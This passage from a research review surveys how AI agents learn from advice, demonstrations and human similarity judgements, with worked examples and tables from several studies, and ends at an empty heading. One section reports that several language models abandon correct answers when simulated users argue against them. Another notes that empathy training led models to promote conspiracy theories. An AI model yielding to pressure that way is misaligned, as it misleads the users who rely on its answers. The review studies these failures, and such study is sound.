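Messages that helped people also tended to help the agent, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.24. Colas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both combine advice and experience in similar ways. But a message that clearly states how to win should help almost any reader, so such weak correlations are little evidence of how people or the agent learn.

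The agent uses the language model to translate a message into suggested rules, and as a speaker model that predicts what someone with given beliefs would write. When Colas and colleagues removed the suggestions in a further experiment, the agent's gain from agent-written advice fell from 0.088 to 0.030. The speaker model alone therefore produced about a third of the gain, and the suggestions added the rest. The researchers didn't test the suggestions alone, so the agent might have done nearly as well with only those. The result is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning about other minds than the overall gain suggests.

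### When the adviser is wrong

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In *avoidGeorge*, one person and one run of the agent received a false warning that the green squares were dangerous. Both avoided green completely for the first three attempts, although the person had read in the instructions that the advice might contain mistakes. Other players touched green about five times on average in those attempts. Two cases can't show how often false warnings have this effect, but they resemble the way children explore less after a lesson.

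A false warning is hard to correct because it stops the learner from collecting the evidence against it. The agent makes this worse by assuming that advisers know the true rules. Suppose one adviser in a hundred would mistake a harmless yellow square for a deadly one. An agent that allowed for this would be only 77% sure that the square was deadly after the warning in the earlier example, instead of 97%.

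Even if the agent doubted the warning more, it might not test it. It plans with its single most probable theory, and as long as yellow is deadly in that theory, touching it loses 100 points in the simulation. The curiosity bonus affects which goal the agent picks but can't outweigh that penalty. To test a doubtful warning, the agent would have to plan with several theories at once or accept a small risk to learn. Colas and colleagues suggest that future agents should also judge how reliable advice is, or choose between several advisers.

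### Passing advice down the generations

The agent can also write advice by describing its most probable theory to the same language model and prompting it for a message to a new player. Colas and colleagues set up chains of ten agents, in which each agent had two lives and then wrote to the next. Performance rose across generations in eight of the games. In the other two, *aliens* and *preconditions*, the first agent had already mastered the game.

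In *relational* and *plaqueAttack*, later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In *relational*, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so even an agent that knows the rules may lose both its lives. *PlaqueAttack* has two good strategies, destroying the attackers or winning back damaged bases, and a message recommending one can keep later agents from trying the other.

The design comes from an experiment with people that Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. They organised 80 people into ten chains of eight and gave each person two lives per game. The first generation completed almost 20 levels across ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. The chains performed about as well as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly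 the same number of lives. Colas and colleagues compare later agents only with the first generation, so their results don't show whether a chain of agents would perform as well as one long-lived agent.

In Tessler and colleagues' study, each player saw the previous player's message in an editable box and could add to it, correct it or leave it alone. When someone failed at a game that the previous player had beaten, the advice usually stayed in the message, and performance often recovered with the next player. The median message grew from two sentences to six over the eight generations.

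In Colas and colleagues' chains, each agent writes a new message based on its best theory. The message leaves out the agent's other 19 theories and how sure it was. The next agent assumes that the writer knew the true rules, so it may be unable to tell a lucky guess from a well-tested rule.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much learning is lost in such chains. Six language models explored 56 small worlds with hidden rules, either as one agent with eight lives or as a chain of eight agents with one life each. Every agent in the chain left a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, and for most of them the chain of eight learned about as much as a single agent did in four lives.

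The length of the notes explained only part of this loss. On the ten worlds where one strong model lost most, the chain scored 1.65 out of 5 in the later lives, compared with 4.24 for the single agent. When each writer could read the full record of earlier lives, the chain reached 3.47 with notes of the same length. Liu concludes that most of the loss comes from writing each note from the previous one. A rule that takes several lives to work out can disappear because no writer sees enough of the evidence. Asking this model to revise the inherited note, as people had done in the earlier experiment, raised the chain's score only to 1.98.

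### Beyond the ten games

The agent had some help that people didn't have. Colas and colleagues wrote the games in VGDL, and the agent looked for theories in the same language, so the true rules were always among the possibilities. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) makes the broader objection that theory-based agents can learn only what VGDL can express, while people build many other kinds of theory.

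A general programming language would remove much of this restriction. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that plays the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 test, keeps notes in plain English, and writes its model of the game in Python. But Python can express far more theories than VGDL, so an agent needs a better way to search them.

The agent also received a list of every object's colour and position, whereas people had to watch the screen. It had to wait a fifth of a second between actions to imitate human reaction time, but the game paused while it computed its next action. One run took between an hour and a day on a powerful graphics processor. People took a median of 49 minutes for the whole session of five games, including writing their advice. The agent learned from about as few lives as people did, but it needed a great deal of computation.

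The agent's theories also could not represent much of what people wrote. Advice such as "take time to look for safe patterns" could apply to almost any game, so it is about equally probable under every theory and the agent learns nothing from it. A person told that an orange square is like the Terminator may understand that it will chase them relentlessly, but the agent had difficulty using such analogies. The prompt for the speaker model makes the mismatch worse because it asks for standardised messages that list every important interaction, which the agent writes but few people do.

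Colas and colleagues tried to check whether human advice was less useful because of its style or because people knew less. They had the agent write messages based on recordings of human play, and other agents learned more from these than from the players' own messages. The researchers concluded that style was the problem. But the agent may have worked out rules from the recordings that the players had missed, so its messages could have contained more knowledge as well as being easier to read.

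They also compared the full agent with LLaMA-3.1-70B playing alone. The language model could plan and keep notes, but it completed at most one level in three of the ten games and none in the other seven. This is weaker evidence that explicit theories are essential than it first appeared, because LLaMA-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and newer models that reason at length before acting do much better. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that several of these newer models learned similar games about as quickly as people, without a built-in game language, although they completed fewer levels overall. The models received no advice from other players, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would use it as well as Colas and colleagues' agent did.

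## Agents that choose when to copy and whom to watch

Colas and colleagues' game-playing agent received advice whether or not it needed any, and it assumed that every adviser knew the rules. By contrast, people copy in some situations and experiment in others, and they watch some people more closely than others. A designer could program these habits into a machine, but a machine might also learn them by itself, since copying a skilled neighbour is often useful.

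### Whether reward alone teaches an agent to copy

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a game called Goal Cycle, in which an agent on a grid has to visit three identical tiles in a hidden order. The first tile it reaches always earns 1 point. After that, a correct tile earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.5, so guessing the second tile loses a quarter of a point on average. A clever agent would use one mistake to work out the order and then score for the rest of the round. Until an agent learns to do that, exploring seems to lose more points than it earns.

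Two experts share the grid with the learner. They play for their own points and don't try to teach, and the learner isn't rewarded for copying them. To make success visible, every agent turns from red to blue as it collects points and back to red after a mistake. The color imitates prestige, since people prefer to learn from those who seem successful.

Agents that trained alone visited one tile and stopped. Agents that trained beside the experts with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did the same. Such an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour by an amount that depends on the reward it received:

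adjustment = Σ (direction that makes the action more likely × reward that followed)

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and pass through a door to reach a reward, and it sees an expert open the door. If the agent itself earns no reward in that round, every term in the sum is zero and it learns nothing from what it saw.

Ndousse and colleagues fixed this by also training the agent to predict what it would see next. An opening door now produces a prediction error, which changes the network even when no reward follows. To predict well, the network also has to represent what the experts tend to do, but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

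With this addition, most training runs ended with a learner that outscored the experts, but some runs failed completely. The successful learners waited while an expert found the order and took the penalties for wrong tiles, then followed the expert. When Ndousse and colleagues removed that penalty, agents learned to explore instead of relying on the experts. Animals similarly copy most when exploring alone is demanding or dangerous.

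Learners that had picked up the habit could use it in other environments. In a game with four tiles and in two larger worlds with walls, they followed new experts and did better than agents that had trained alone or had learned to imitate recorded actions. In the maze, they kept this advantage even when two agents that moved at random joined the experts.

In one run that the researchers followed closely, the habit made the agent dependent on experts. It could solve the game alone at first, but after about 500,000 rounds it explored only when an expert was present. Switching to a mixture of 75% solo and 25% social rounds fixed this, and the agent then did better alone than agents that had never trained with anyone else.

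### Remembering what the expert did

Remembering what someone did is more useful than following them. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents to follow an expert and remember what it did, in a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with hills and obstacles. The expert was usually a scripted bot. With five goals, a random order has only a one in twelve chance of being correct, so a demonstration is very useful.

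They measured what an agent got from the expert with this formula:

transmission = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. The three A terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole round, never appears, or leaves halfway. An agent that scores nothing alone gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 if it follows the expert perfectly but forgets as soon as the expert leaves. It gets 1 if it also remembers. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0.

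The researchers then removed the ingredients of the training one at a time:

| Ingredient | What it adds | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A network that carries information forward within a round | The agent scored nothing |
| Expert | Someone to watch | The agent learned to avoid the goals |
| Attention loss | The agent has to predict where the expert is | The agent treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing |
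| Expert dropout | The expert vanishes and reappears at random | The agent followed but didn't remember |
| Varied worlds | Terrain and games get harder as the agent improves | Scores in complex worlds were much lower |

In a simple world, the full agent first explored, then learned to follow an expert, then to remember, and finally to find the order by its own experiments. Agents that never had an expert didn't reach the last stage, so copying was a step towards learning to act without one.

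Bhoopchand and colleagues tested recall by removing the expert after the first of ten equal periods. The agent kept scoring well for several periods after the expert left, although its training rounds had lasted only two periods. It also learned from the recorded movements of a person. In another test, borrowed from research on animals, the expert visited the goals in one of two equally good directions. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

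These tests show that the information came from the demonstration, but not exactly what the agent remembered. It could have stored the order of the goals or just a route between places. Moving the goals after the expert left would tell the two apart. The only human demonstrator was a member of the research team, so it is also unclear how well the agent would learn from people in general.

Bhoopchand and colleagues call this ability a cognitive gadget, after Heyes's theory that children acquire their skill at social learning. The attention loss plays much the same role as the interest in faces and voices that Heyes thinks children inherit. Their agent shows that imitation can develop from ordinary reward plus training to notice others. That makes Heyes's view more plausible, but the researchers don't offer the agent as a model of how children develop.

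The agent copied bad demonstrations just as faithfully. When the bot visited the goals in the wrong order, the agent did too, and continued to after the bot left. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never needed to judge whether to copy one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mix of experts, including careless ones and ones with different aims, so that an agent learns when to copy.

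### When watching is worth the cost

A selective learner has to judge whether a demonstration is worth watching before seeing it. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, studied how people do this in a treasure hunt. To reach a chest behind a coloured barrier, the player needs an amulet that only one of several wizards has. On each turn, the player either moves or watches another character take a step. The player loses 3 points for moving, 5 for asking a wizard and 1 for watching. An expert character knows which wizard has the amulet but may want a different chest, in which case its path may not reveal the right wizard.

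The model of the player uses inverse planning to infer what the other character wants and believes. It then estimates the cost of watching first and acting afterwards:

Q_watch = Σ pᵢ × (c × Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about the character's goal and beliefs, and pᵢ is its probability. If that hypothesis is true, Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch before learning which wizard to visit or finding out that the hypothesis was wrong. The cost of watching one step is c, and Cᵢ is the cost of finishing after watching. The player watches only if Q_watch is below C_self, the cost of acting now, and compares the two again after every step.

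Suppose two wizards stand on opposite sides of the player, each four steps away, and the chest is six steps from either wizard. If the player tries the right wizard first, the player loses 4 × 3 + 5 + 6 × 3 = 35 points. If the player tries the wrong one first, the player has to walk eight more steps and ask again, which brings the total to 64. A player who acts now therefore loses 49.5 points on average. If an expert is certain to reveal the right wizard within six steps, a player who watches and then acts loses 6 + 35 = 41 points, so the player should watch.

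But the expert may be heading for a chest with no barrier. If the player needs six steps to realise this, watching brings the total to 6 + 49.5 = 55.5. With a 50% chance that the expert needs the amulet, Q_watch is 48.25, which is only slightly below 49.5, so watching is barely worth it. With a 25% chance, Q_watch is about 51.9, and the player should act. Watching is the better choice when the chance is above 41%.

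Ying and colleagues' formula for C_self is cruder than this. It counts a visit to every possible wizard, as if the amulet always turned up last, so it puts the loss from acting now at 64 points in this example. This overstates the value of watching, and at 25% the model would still watch.

They ran four experiments with different players, 298 in total after exclusions. For comparison, they removed one part of the model at a time. One reduced version weighed costs without reasoning about what the other character wanted. Another reasoned about the character's mind but not about whether watching was worth the cost. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and how long people watched, with separate figures where there were two characters:

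| Characters to watch | Chests | Full model | No reasoning about minds | No weighing of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| One expert | 3 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Two experts | 3 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.27 |
| An expert and a novice | 3 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.23 |

Ying and colleagues also calculated concordance, a stricter measure than correlation because predictions must match the actual amounts as well as rise and fall with them. The full model reached 0.89 across the experiments, and no reduced version got above 0.21. The researchers had set all the full model's parameters in advance instead of fitting them to people's choices.

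The model that didn't weigh costs watched too much. When the wizards were close to the start, people went and asked them, but this model kept watching. The model that didn't reason about minds couldn't infer whether the other character's path would be useful. It also decided only once, at the start, whether to watch for a fixed time. Some of its failure may come from never reconsidering, so the comparison probably overstates how much reasoning about minds contributes.

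In the last experiment, players knew which character was the expert but didn't always watch that one. A novice tries the nearest wizard first, and if it then heads for another, the first one didn't have the amulet. When there were few wizards, seeing this could quickly reveal which one had the amulet, and people watched the novice. When there were many, it ruled out only one of them, and people preferred to watch the expert. Both the people and the model chose the more informative character, even when the other one knew more.

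People watched more than the model predicted, even though its formula overstates the downside of acting alone. They tended to watch the second character even when the model predicted they would ignore it entirely. Ying and colleagues suggest that people were hedging against mistakes in their own reasoning, or were just curious.

### When everyone copies

Language models can also decide when to copy, but they don't necessarily benefit. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. An agent could look at what another agent had just chosen and earned. Each agent had a limited number of tokens per round, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and thinking about whom to look at used some of them.

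A simple algorithm earned about 0.26 points more per round when it could observe others, so the information was useful. Three fairly small language models showed no clear gain over solo agents at the same cost. They also earned 30% to 52% less per token, though only the 52% drop was statistically significant.

The agents usually copied good options. In 93% of the cases that could be compared, agents using the worst-performing model copied an option that was better than the best one they had found alone. But these agents soon settled on a few good options and stopped trying the rest, so although copying helped each agent, the group made fewer discoveries for others to copy. Another model often used so many tokens deciding whom to observe that it had none left to choose an option. Forcing agents to explore fixed the first problem and reserving tokens for the choice fixed the second, but neither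 gave the social groups a reliable advantage.

Jha and colleagues also let two larger models write, revise and copy instructions for a harder task. Copying helped one improve sooner and lowered the other's costs, but neither clearly beat solo learners at equal cost. Stronger models might do better, but these results suggest that access to good examples is not enough and that a machine may have to learn when to stop copying.

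### Learning from corrected mistakes

Much of what people can learn by watching comes from interactions between others, such as an expert correcting a novice. In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) investigated what a transformer can learn from records of such corrections. Each record was a path across a 20-by-20 grid with some penalty areas. The novice knew where the goal was but not which areas to avoid. After the novice spent two moves in a penalty area, the expert took over and finished the path.

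Yu and colleagues trained small transformers on 100,000 paths, some only on expert paths and others only on novice paths with corrections. When the start was in a penalized area, models trained on expert paths couldn't produce a valid path, because experts never enter such areas. Models trained on corrected novice paths often got out and reached the goal. But when they started outside a penalized area and the direct route passed through it, these models tended to go straight in, as the novices had.

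The second study added an arbitrary symbol before each stretch of path to mark whether a novice or an expert had produced it. Only 500 of the paths, or 0.5%, came from an expert acting alone. When Yu and colleagues gave the model the expert marker, it produced the best route about 30% of the time in cases where an area that carried a penalty was in the way. Models trained without markers almost never did. Their success rose only in proportion to the share of expert paths, since they had no marker to indicate which behaviour to reproduce.

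However, the models trained with expert markers failed completely when the request left the marker out. Omitting some of the markers during training helped modestly. Without a marker in the request, the models trained this way succeeded about as often as expert paths appeared in the data, which is very rarely when only 0.5% of paths are expert ones. With the marker, they still did better than that.

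When expert paths made up 5% of the data or less, models also learned more from novices whom an expert corrected than from uncorrected novices. This is better evidence for keeping track of sources than for theory of mind, because the researchers supplied the markers and the models never had to infer who was competent.

### Ignorant and dishonest teachers

A machine usually has to judge its teachers without such labels. Six-year-olds can already do some of this, giving low ratings to a teacher who leaves things out. Psychologists call the broader ability epistemic vigilance, which *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the mechanisms by which people avoid being misinformed. People judge the source by whether the speaker seems competent and well-meaning, and they judge the content by checking it against what they already know. They also consider the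 speaker's incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people see research as less credible once they learn it was privately funded.

A learner can be vigilant and still follow advice. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and an adviser names a box. There is a 60% chance that the adviser knows the answer and is honest, a 30% chance that they are guessing, and a 10% chance that they know the answer and are lying. The advice is right with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the learner should follow it. If it turns out to be wrong, the adviser can't be the honest expert. The probability that they were guessing rises to 0.15 / 0.25 = 60%, and the probability that they were lying rises to 40%. If they don't change tactics, their next piece of advice has only a 30% chance of being right, so the learner should choose the other box.

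In this game, the learner can therefore benefit from the advice of a known liar, but never from that of someone who guesses. Real liars are harder to exploit because they can tell the truth until it matters, or change their lies once the learner catches on. A fixed level of trust doesn't work against them, so the learner has to consider what the adviser wants and what the adviser expects the learner to do.

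Basta and colleagues tested the vigilance of seven language models by having simulated users dispute their answers. On questions a model consistently got right, the user argued for a wrong answer. On questions it consistently got wrong, the user argued for the right one. The researchers measured how well each model told the two apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model gave in when the user was right, and F is how often it gave in when the user was wrong. The function z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that gives in 80% of the time in both cases scores 0. One that gives in 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% of the time when the user is wrong scores about 1.7.

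Only OpenAI's GPT-6 models were good at distinguishing valid corrections from bad ones. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't check, five of the seven models gave in more readily, and four became worse at making this distinction. Instructing the models to change an answer only for good reasons mostly changed how often they gave in overall, and helped just one distinguish better.

Even a high score doesn't prove that a model recognises a good correction. The model may just be less sure of its wrong answers and so give them up more easily. Vigilance in conversation also didn't predict vigilance in action. Five models, including some that readily abandoned correct answers in conversation, never changed an account for an unverified user when acting as customer-support agents.

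### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a machine can choose its teachers, always asking the most reliable one can be a mistake. The machine learns a reward function by asking people which of two things they prefer. The people are all noisily rational, but their values of β differ, so some pick the better option more reliably than others.

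Suppose the machine already knows that A is better than B, but thinks it equally likely that the difference is 0.2 or 2. A perfectly rational person will choose A in both cases, so the machine learns nothing by asking them. Someone with β = 1 will choose B 45% of the time if the difference is small, but only 12% of the time if it is large. If that person chooses B, the probability that the difference is small rises from 50% to 79%. If they choose A, it falls to 38%. Both answers are informative because this person makes more mistakes when the options are close.

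When the machine is uncertain which option is better, querying a more rational person is usually more useful. Someone with β = 0 chooses at random, so querying them is never useful. In a simulation with 21 teachers, Barnett and colleagues' method selected whichever teacher was expected to improve the machine's beliefs most. It selected the most rational teachers first, to learn which restaurant features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward function more accurately than a machine that always queried the most rational teacher.

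The method depends on knowing every teacher's β. In the example, someone with β = 1 chooses B 45% of the time when the difference is 0.2, and so does someone with β = 0.1 when the difference is 2. The machine can't distinguish a careful person who is nearly indifferent from a careless one with a strong preference from these choices alone. Barnett and colleagues also leave out systematic biases, which can't be treated as random slips.

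These results are a good reason to record who taught what when a machine learns from many people. If the machine pools everything, a few expert examples may be lost among thousands of poor ones, as they were for Yu and colleagues' models without markers. It also can't learn from someone's past errors or use differences in reliability to decide whom to ask. Ying and colleagues' model doesn't learn from past errors either, because it treats every trial as new.

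Knowing who is reliable isn't enough when people want different things. Barnett and colleagues assume that all teachers share one reward function and differ only in how often they make mistakes. Suppose six out of ten people love spicy food, the other four hate it, and a machine asks each of them to choose between a spicy dish and a mild one. If the machine assumes a shared reward function and β = 1, it will treat the four mild choices as mistakes and conclude that everyone slightly prefers spicy food, by about 0.4 points, which is wrong for all ten people.

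## Whether human-like representations help a machine learn human values

People can give a machine feedback on only a small share of the actions it might take, so the machine must work out which other actions the feedback applies to. Someone who scolds a robot for stealing sweets also wants it not to steal wallets. Whether the robot infers this depends on whether it treats the two actions as similar. A system's representation is the way it encodes things and relates them to each other. Representational alignment is how closely a machine's similarity judgments match people's.

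### Comparing two sets of judgements

To measure it, researchers usually ask people and the machine how similar each pair of items is, then correlate the two sets of answers. Take three actions: stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, and paying for a cup of coffee. These ratings are invented:

| Pair | People (0 to 100) | People's rank | Machine (0 to 1) | Machine's rank |
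|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing, refusing to pay | 80 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Refusing to pay, buying coffee | 20 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Stealing, buying coffee | 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |

The machine has gone by the wording and put the two actions that mention paying together. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 0) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

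A value of 1 means both put the pairs in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite. Only the ranks count, so the machine can use a different scale or give higher ratings overall without changing the value.

The disagreement affects what each would learn from feedback. Suppose a learner finds out that people give stealing a moral score of 10 out of 100 and buying coffee a score of 90. It can predict the score for refusing to pay the driver by averaging the two scores, weighting each by how similar that action is to refusing to pay. People's similarities give a prediction of (80 × 10 + 20 × 90) / 100 = 26. The machine's similarities give (0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 90) / 0.9 ≈ 63, so the machine would expect people to approve.

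### Learning what people approve of

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, including those three. They had 200 people rate how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, such as morality, fairness, honesty, popularity or difficulty.

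A simulated agent then had 1,000 turns to learn the ratings for one quality. On each turn it chose from ten actions and received a score close to people's average rating of the action it chose. The agent predicted scores with a more sophisticated method related to the weighted average above, and it couldn't change the similarities it started with. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without feedback. They recorded its average score and how often it chose a "bad" action, one that people rated below 50. Bad choices during learning matter because a machine that learns from real users could harm them before it has learned which actions are bad.

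The researchers calculated similarities from made-up morality scores, and reduced alignment by replacing some of the scores with random ones first. In over 2,300 runs, better-aligned agents chose fewer immoral actions (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80 for three learning methods) and learned in fewer turns (−0.61 to −0.74). Below a certain level of alignment, agents did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity. But a perfectly aligned agent's similarities came from the same scores it was trying to learn, so we would expect alignment to help.

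The experiment with human ratings is a fairer test, because the people who rated similarity weren't asked about morality. The researchers gave the agent similarities from 20 language models, whose alignment with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. For morality, alignment correlated with the agent's average score on new actions (0.63) and with its number of bad choices (−0.69). Average scores on new actions also rose with alignment for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult.

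Alignment on how similar the new actions were to the familiar ones mattered most. On its own, it had a correlation of 0.77 with the average score, compared with 0.50 for alignment on pairs of familiar actions. Wynn and colleagues had predicted this mathematically. Part of the reason may be that the prediction is a weighted average, so a mistaken similarity between an old action and a new one directly changes it.

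Alignment made less difference while the agent was still learning. Its correlation with the agent's average morality score was 0.36, and better-aligned agents made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14). These agents chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. Counting all actions below a sharp cutoff as equally bad is therefore a poor way to measure harm.

The 20 sets of similarities may also differ in ways other than how human-like they are. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that alignment with people's similarity judgements correlates with results on some general tests of ability, so this alignment may partly reflect how good a model is overall. A further test by Wynn and colleagues provides better evidence. They gradually moved each model's similarities towards people's, and the agent's performance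 improved for every model.

As a control, they also had agents learn something with no moral content, the number of characters in each description, and gave some agents similarities based only on length:

| What the agent had to learn | Similarities | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
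| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

Human similarity judgments helped a great deal with learning morality but were not the best choice for learning lengths, at least during the learning phase. On new actions, the length-based agent did slightly worse even on the length task, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to an unlucky split of the actions in a few runs.

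Length is a weak baseline, though, because almost any measure of meaning would be more useful for moral questions. A stronger control would use similarities that track how harmful actions are but otherwise bear no resemblance to human similarity judgments. If an agent did just as well with those, it would mean that similarities have to be relevant to the task, and that human ones help only because they are usually relevant.

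Language models that chose actions themselves had little left to learn. Wynn and colleagues tested nine chatbots, and even the worst made an average of only 2.9 bad choices. The chatbots' alignment with people was barely correlated with their average score (0.10). The researchers attribute this to extensive training on human preferences. Today's models probably need even less help with ordinary morality, so human-like representations may be more useful for learning what a particular person or culture values. The experiment provides little evidence about that, because the researchers averaged ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

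Similarity still influences what language models learn, however. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values from Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave. The effect of training on one value tended to spread to values that produced similar activity inside the model when it applied them (a correlation of 0.45). Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted this spread (0.05). Liu and colleagues mention a case in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, a side effect few people would expect from the word "empathetic". They didn't test whether the models and people treat the same values as similar, so their results don't show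 that more human-like representations would prevent such side effects.

### When a learner divides up the world differently

Wynn and colleagues' agents received people's ratings directly. A machine that learns from demonstrations also has to account for how the demonstrator understands the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She could go to a fast-food restaurant on the street or to a bakery in a courtyard, which she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She goes to the restaurant.

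Suppose a machine initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either place. If it assumes that she sees the building as a way through, it will conclude that she prefers fast food, since otherwise she would have gone to the bakery. But suppose that 80% of people see the building only as an obstacle. Someone who prefers the bakery would then still end up at the restaurant 80% of the time, and the probability that Alice prefers fast food is only

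(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 56%

If she goes to the bakery on another day, when she can reach it from the street, the machine can infer both what she prefers and what she had overlooked.

Rane and colleagues simulated this with three mazes in which some walls had passages through them. In the hardest case, the demonstrator ignored the passages, reached the preferred goal in one maze and settled for the other goal in two. A learner that inferred only preferences assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. A learner that also inferred whether the demonstrator understood the passages got it right, as did 70% of 100 human participants. In the three easier cases, at least 98% of participants were right. Participants' judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the second learner's and 0.76 with the first's, but these figures are very rough because there were only four cases. The instructions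 had warned participants that people might overlook the passages, and the second learner had to consider only this one misunderstanding, when far more are possible in real life.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that machines need to share people's concepts before they can share their values. Young children think that a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child who both want to share the juice fairly may therefore disagree about what is fair. Machines can differ from people in stranger ways. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind wolves in pictures. A machine with that concept might protect snow if someone told it to protect wolves.

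These examples support different requirements. The classifier needs a better concept, but the machine watching Alice already has a more accurate model of the building than she does. Adopting her view would make it less helpful, so it needs to represent her view while keeping its own. Alice's mistake is also closer to missing a fact than to lacking a concept, and inverse planning can already account for what people know, as in the food truck example. So the maze experiment is good evidence for modelling what people understand, but weaker evidence that a machine must use the same concepts people do.

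### Putting human similarities into vision models

For machines that do need better concepts, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to change which images a network represents as similar after it has been trained. The data came from a task in which people choose the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish. Most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on features such as texture and background colour, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025).

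There were 4.7 million human choices available, but they covered only 1,854 pictures. Training a large model directly on so few pictures makes it forget much of what it knew, so the researchers worked in three steps:

1. They took an existing vision model and trained only a small additional layer to match people's choices, including how divided people were likely to be. This became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher to judge ten million new sets of three, drawn from a collection of over a million pictures. Each set had two pictures from one group that the teacher considered similar and one from another group.
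3. They trained other models, the students, to match the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for changing their connections too much.

The researchers then collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Random guessing would match people a third of the time, and on broad comparisons the worst of the original models did little better:

| What the comparison required | Original models | Students after training | How often one person agreed with the rest |
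|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing very different kinds of things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Comparing things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Spotting the one from another category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The students could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice. One of the original models placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, and training moved the lizards towards other animals. After training, the students were also less certain about the broad comparisons that took people longer, a pattern the original models had hardly shown.

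Training improved the models' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each. The models also did better when the test pictures differed from the training pictures, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they fool machines. Kumar and colleagues had used descriptions and programs to make a small network more human-like, and these results suggest that similarity judgements can have a similar effect on large ones. The tasks involved recognising objects, so the results support the claim that human similarity judgements help machines generalise, but they don't show whether those judgements help machines learn values.

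A higher alignment score also doesn't show why a machine agrees with people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) broke down the odd-one-out choices of people and of a vision network into about 70 properties each. People relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is food, while the network relied much more on appearance, such as whether it is round or green. The two often lead to the same choice, since many foods are round or green, but they could lead to different choices in an unfamiliar case. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that perfect alignment may not be desirable, because human judgement has flaws.

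### Sharing people's concepts without their aims

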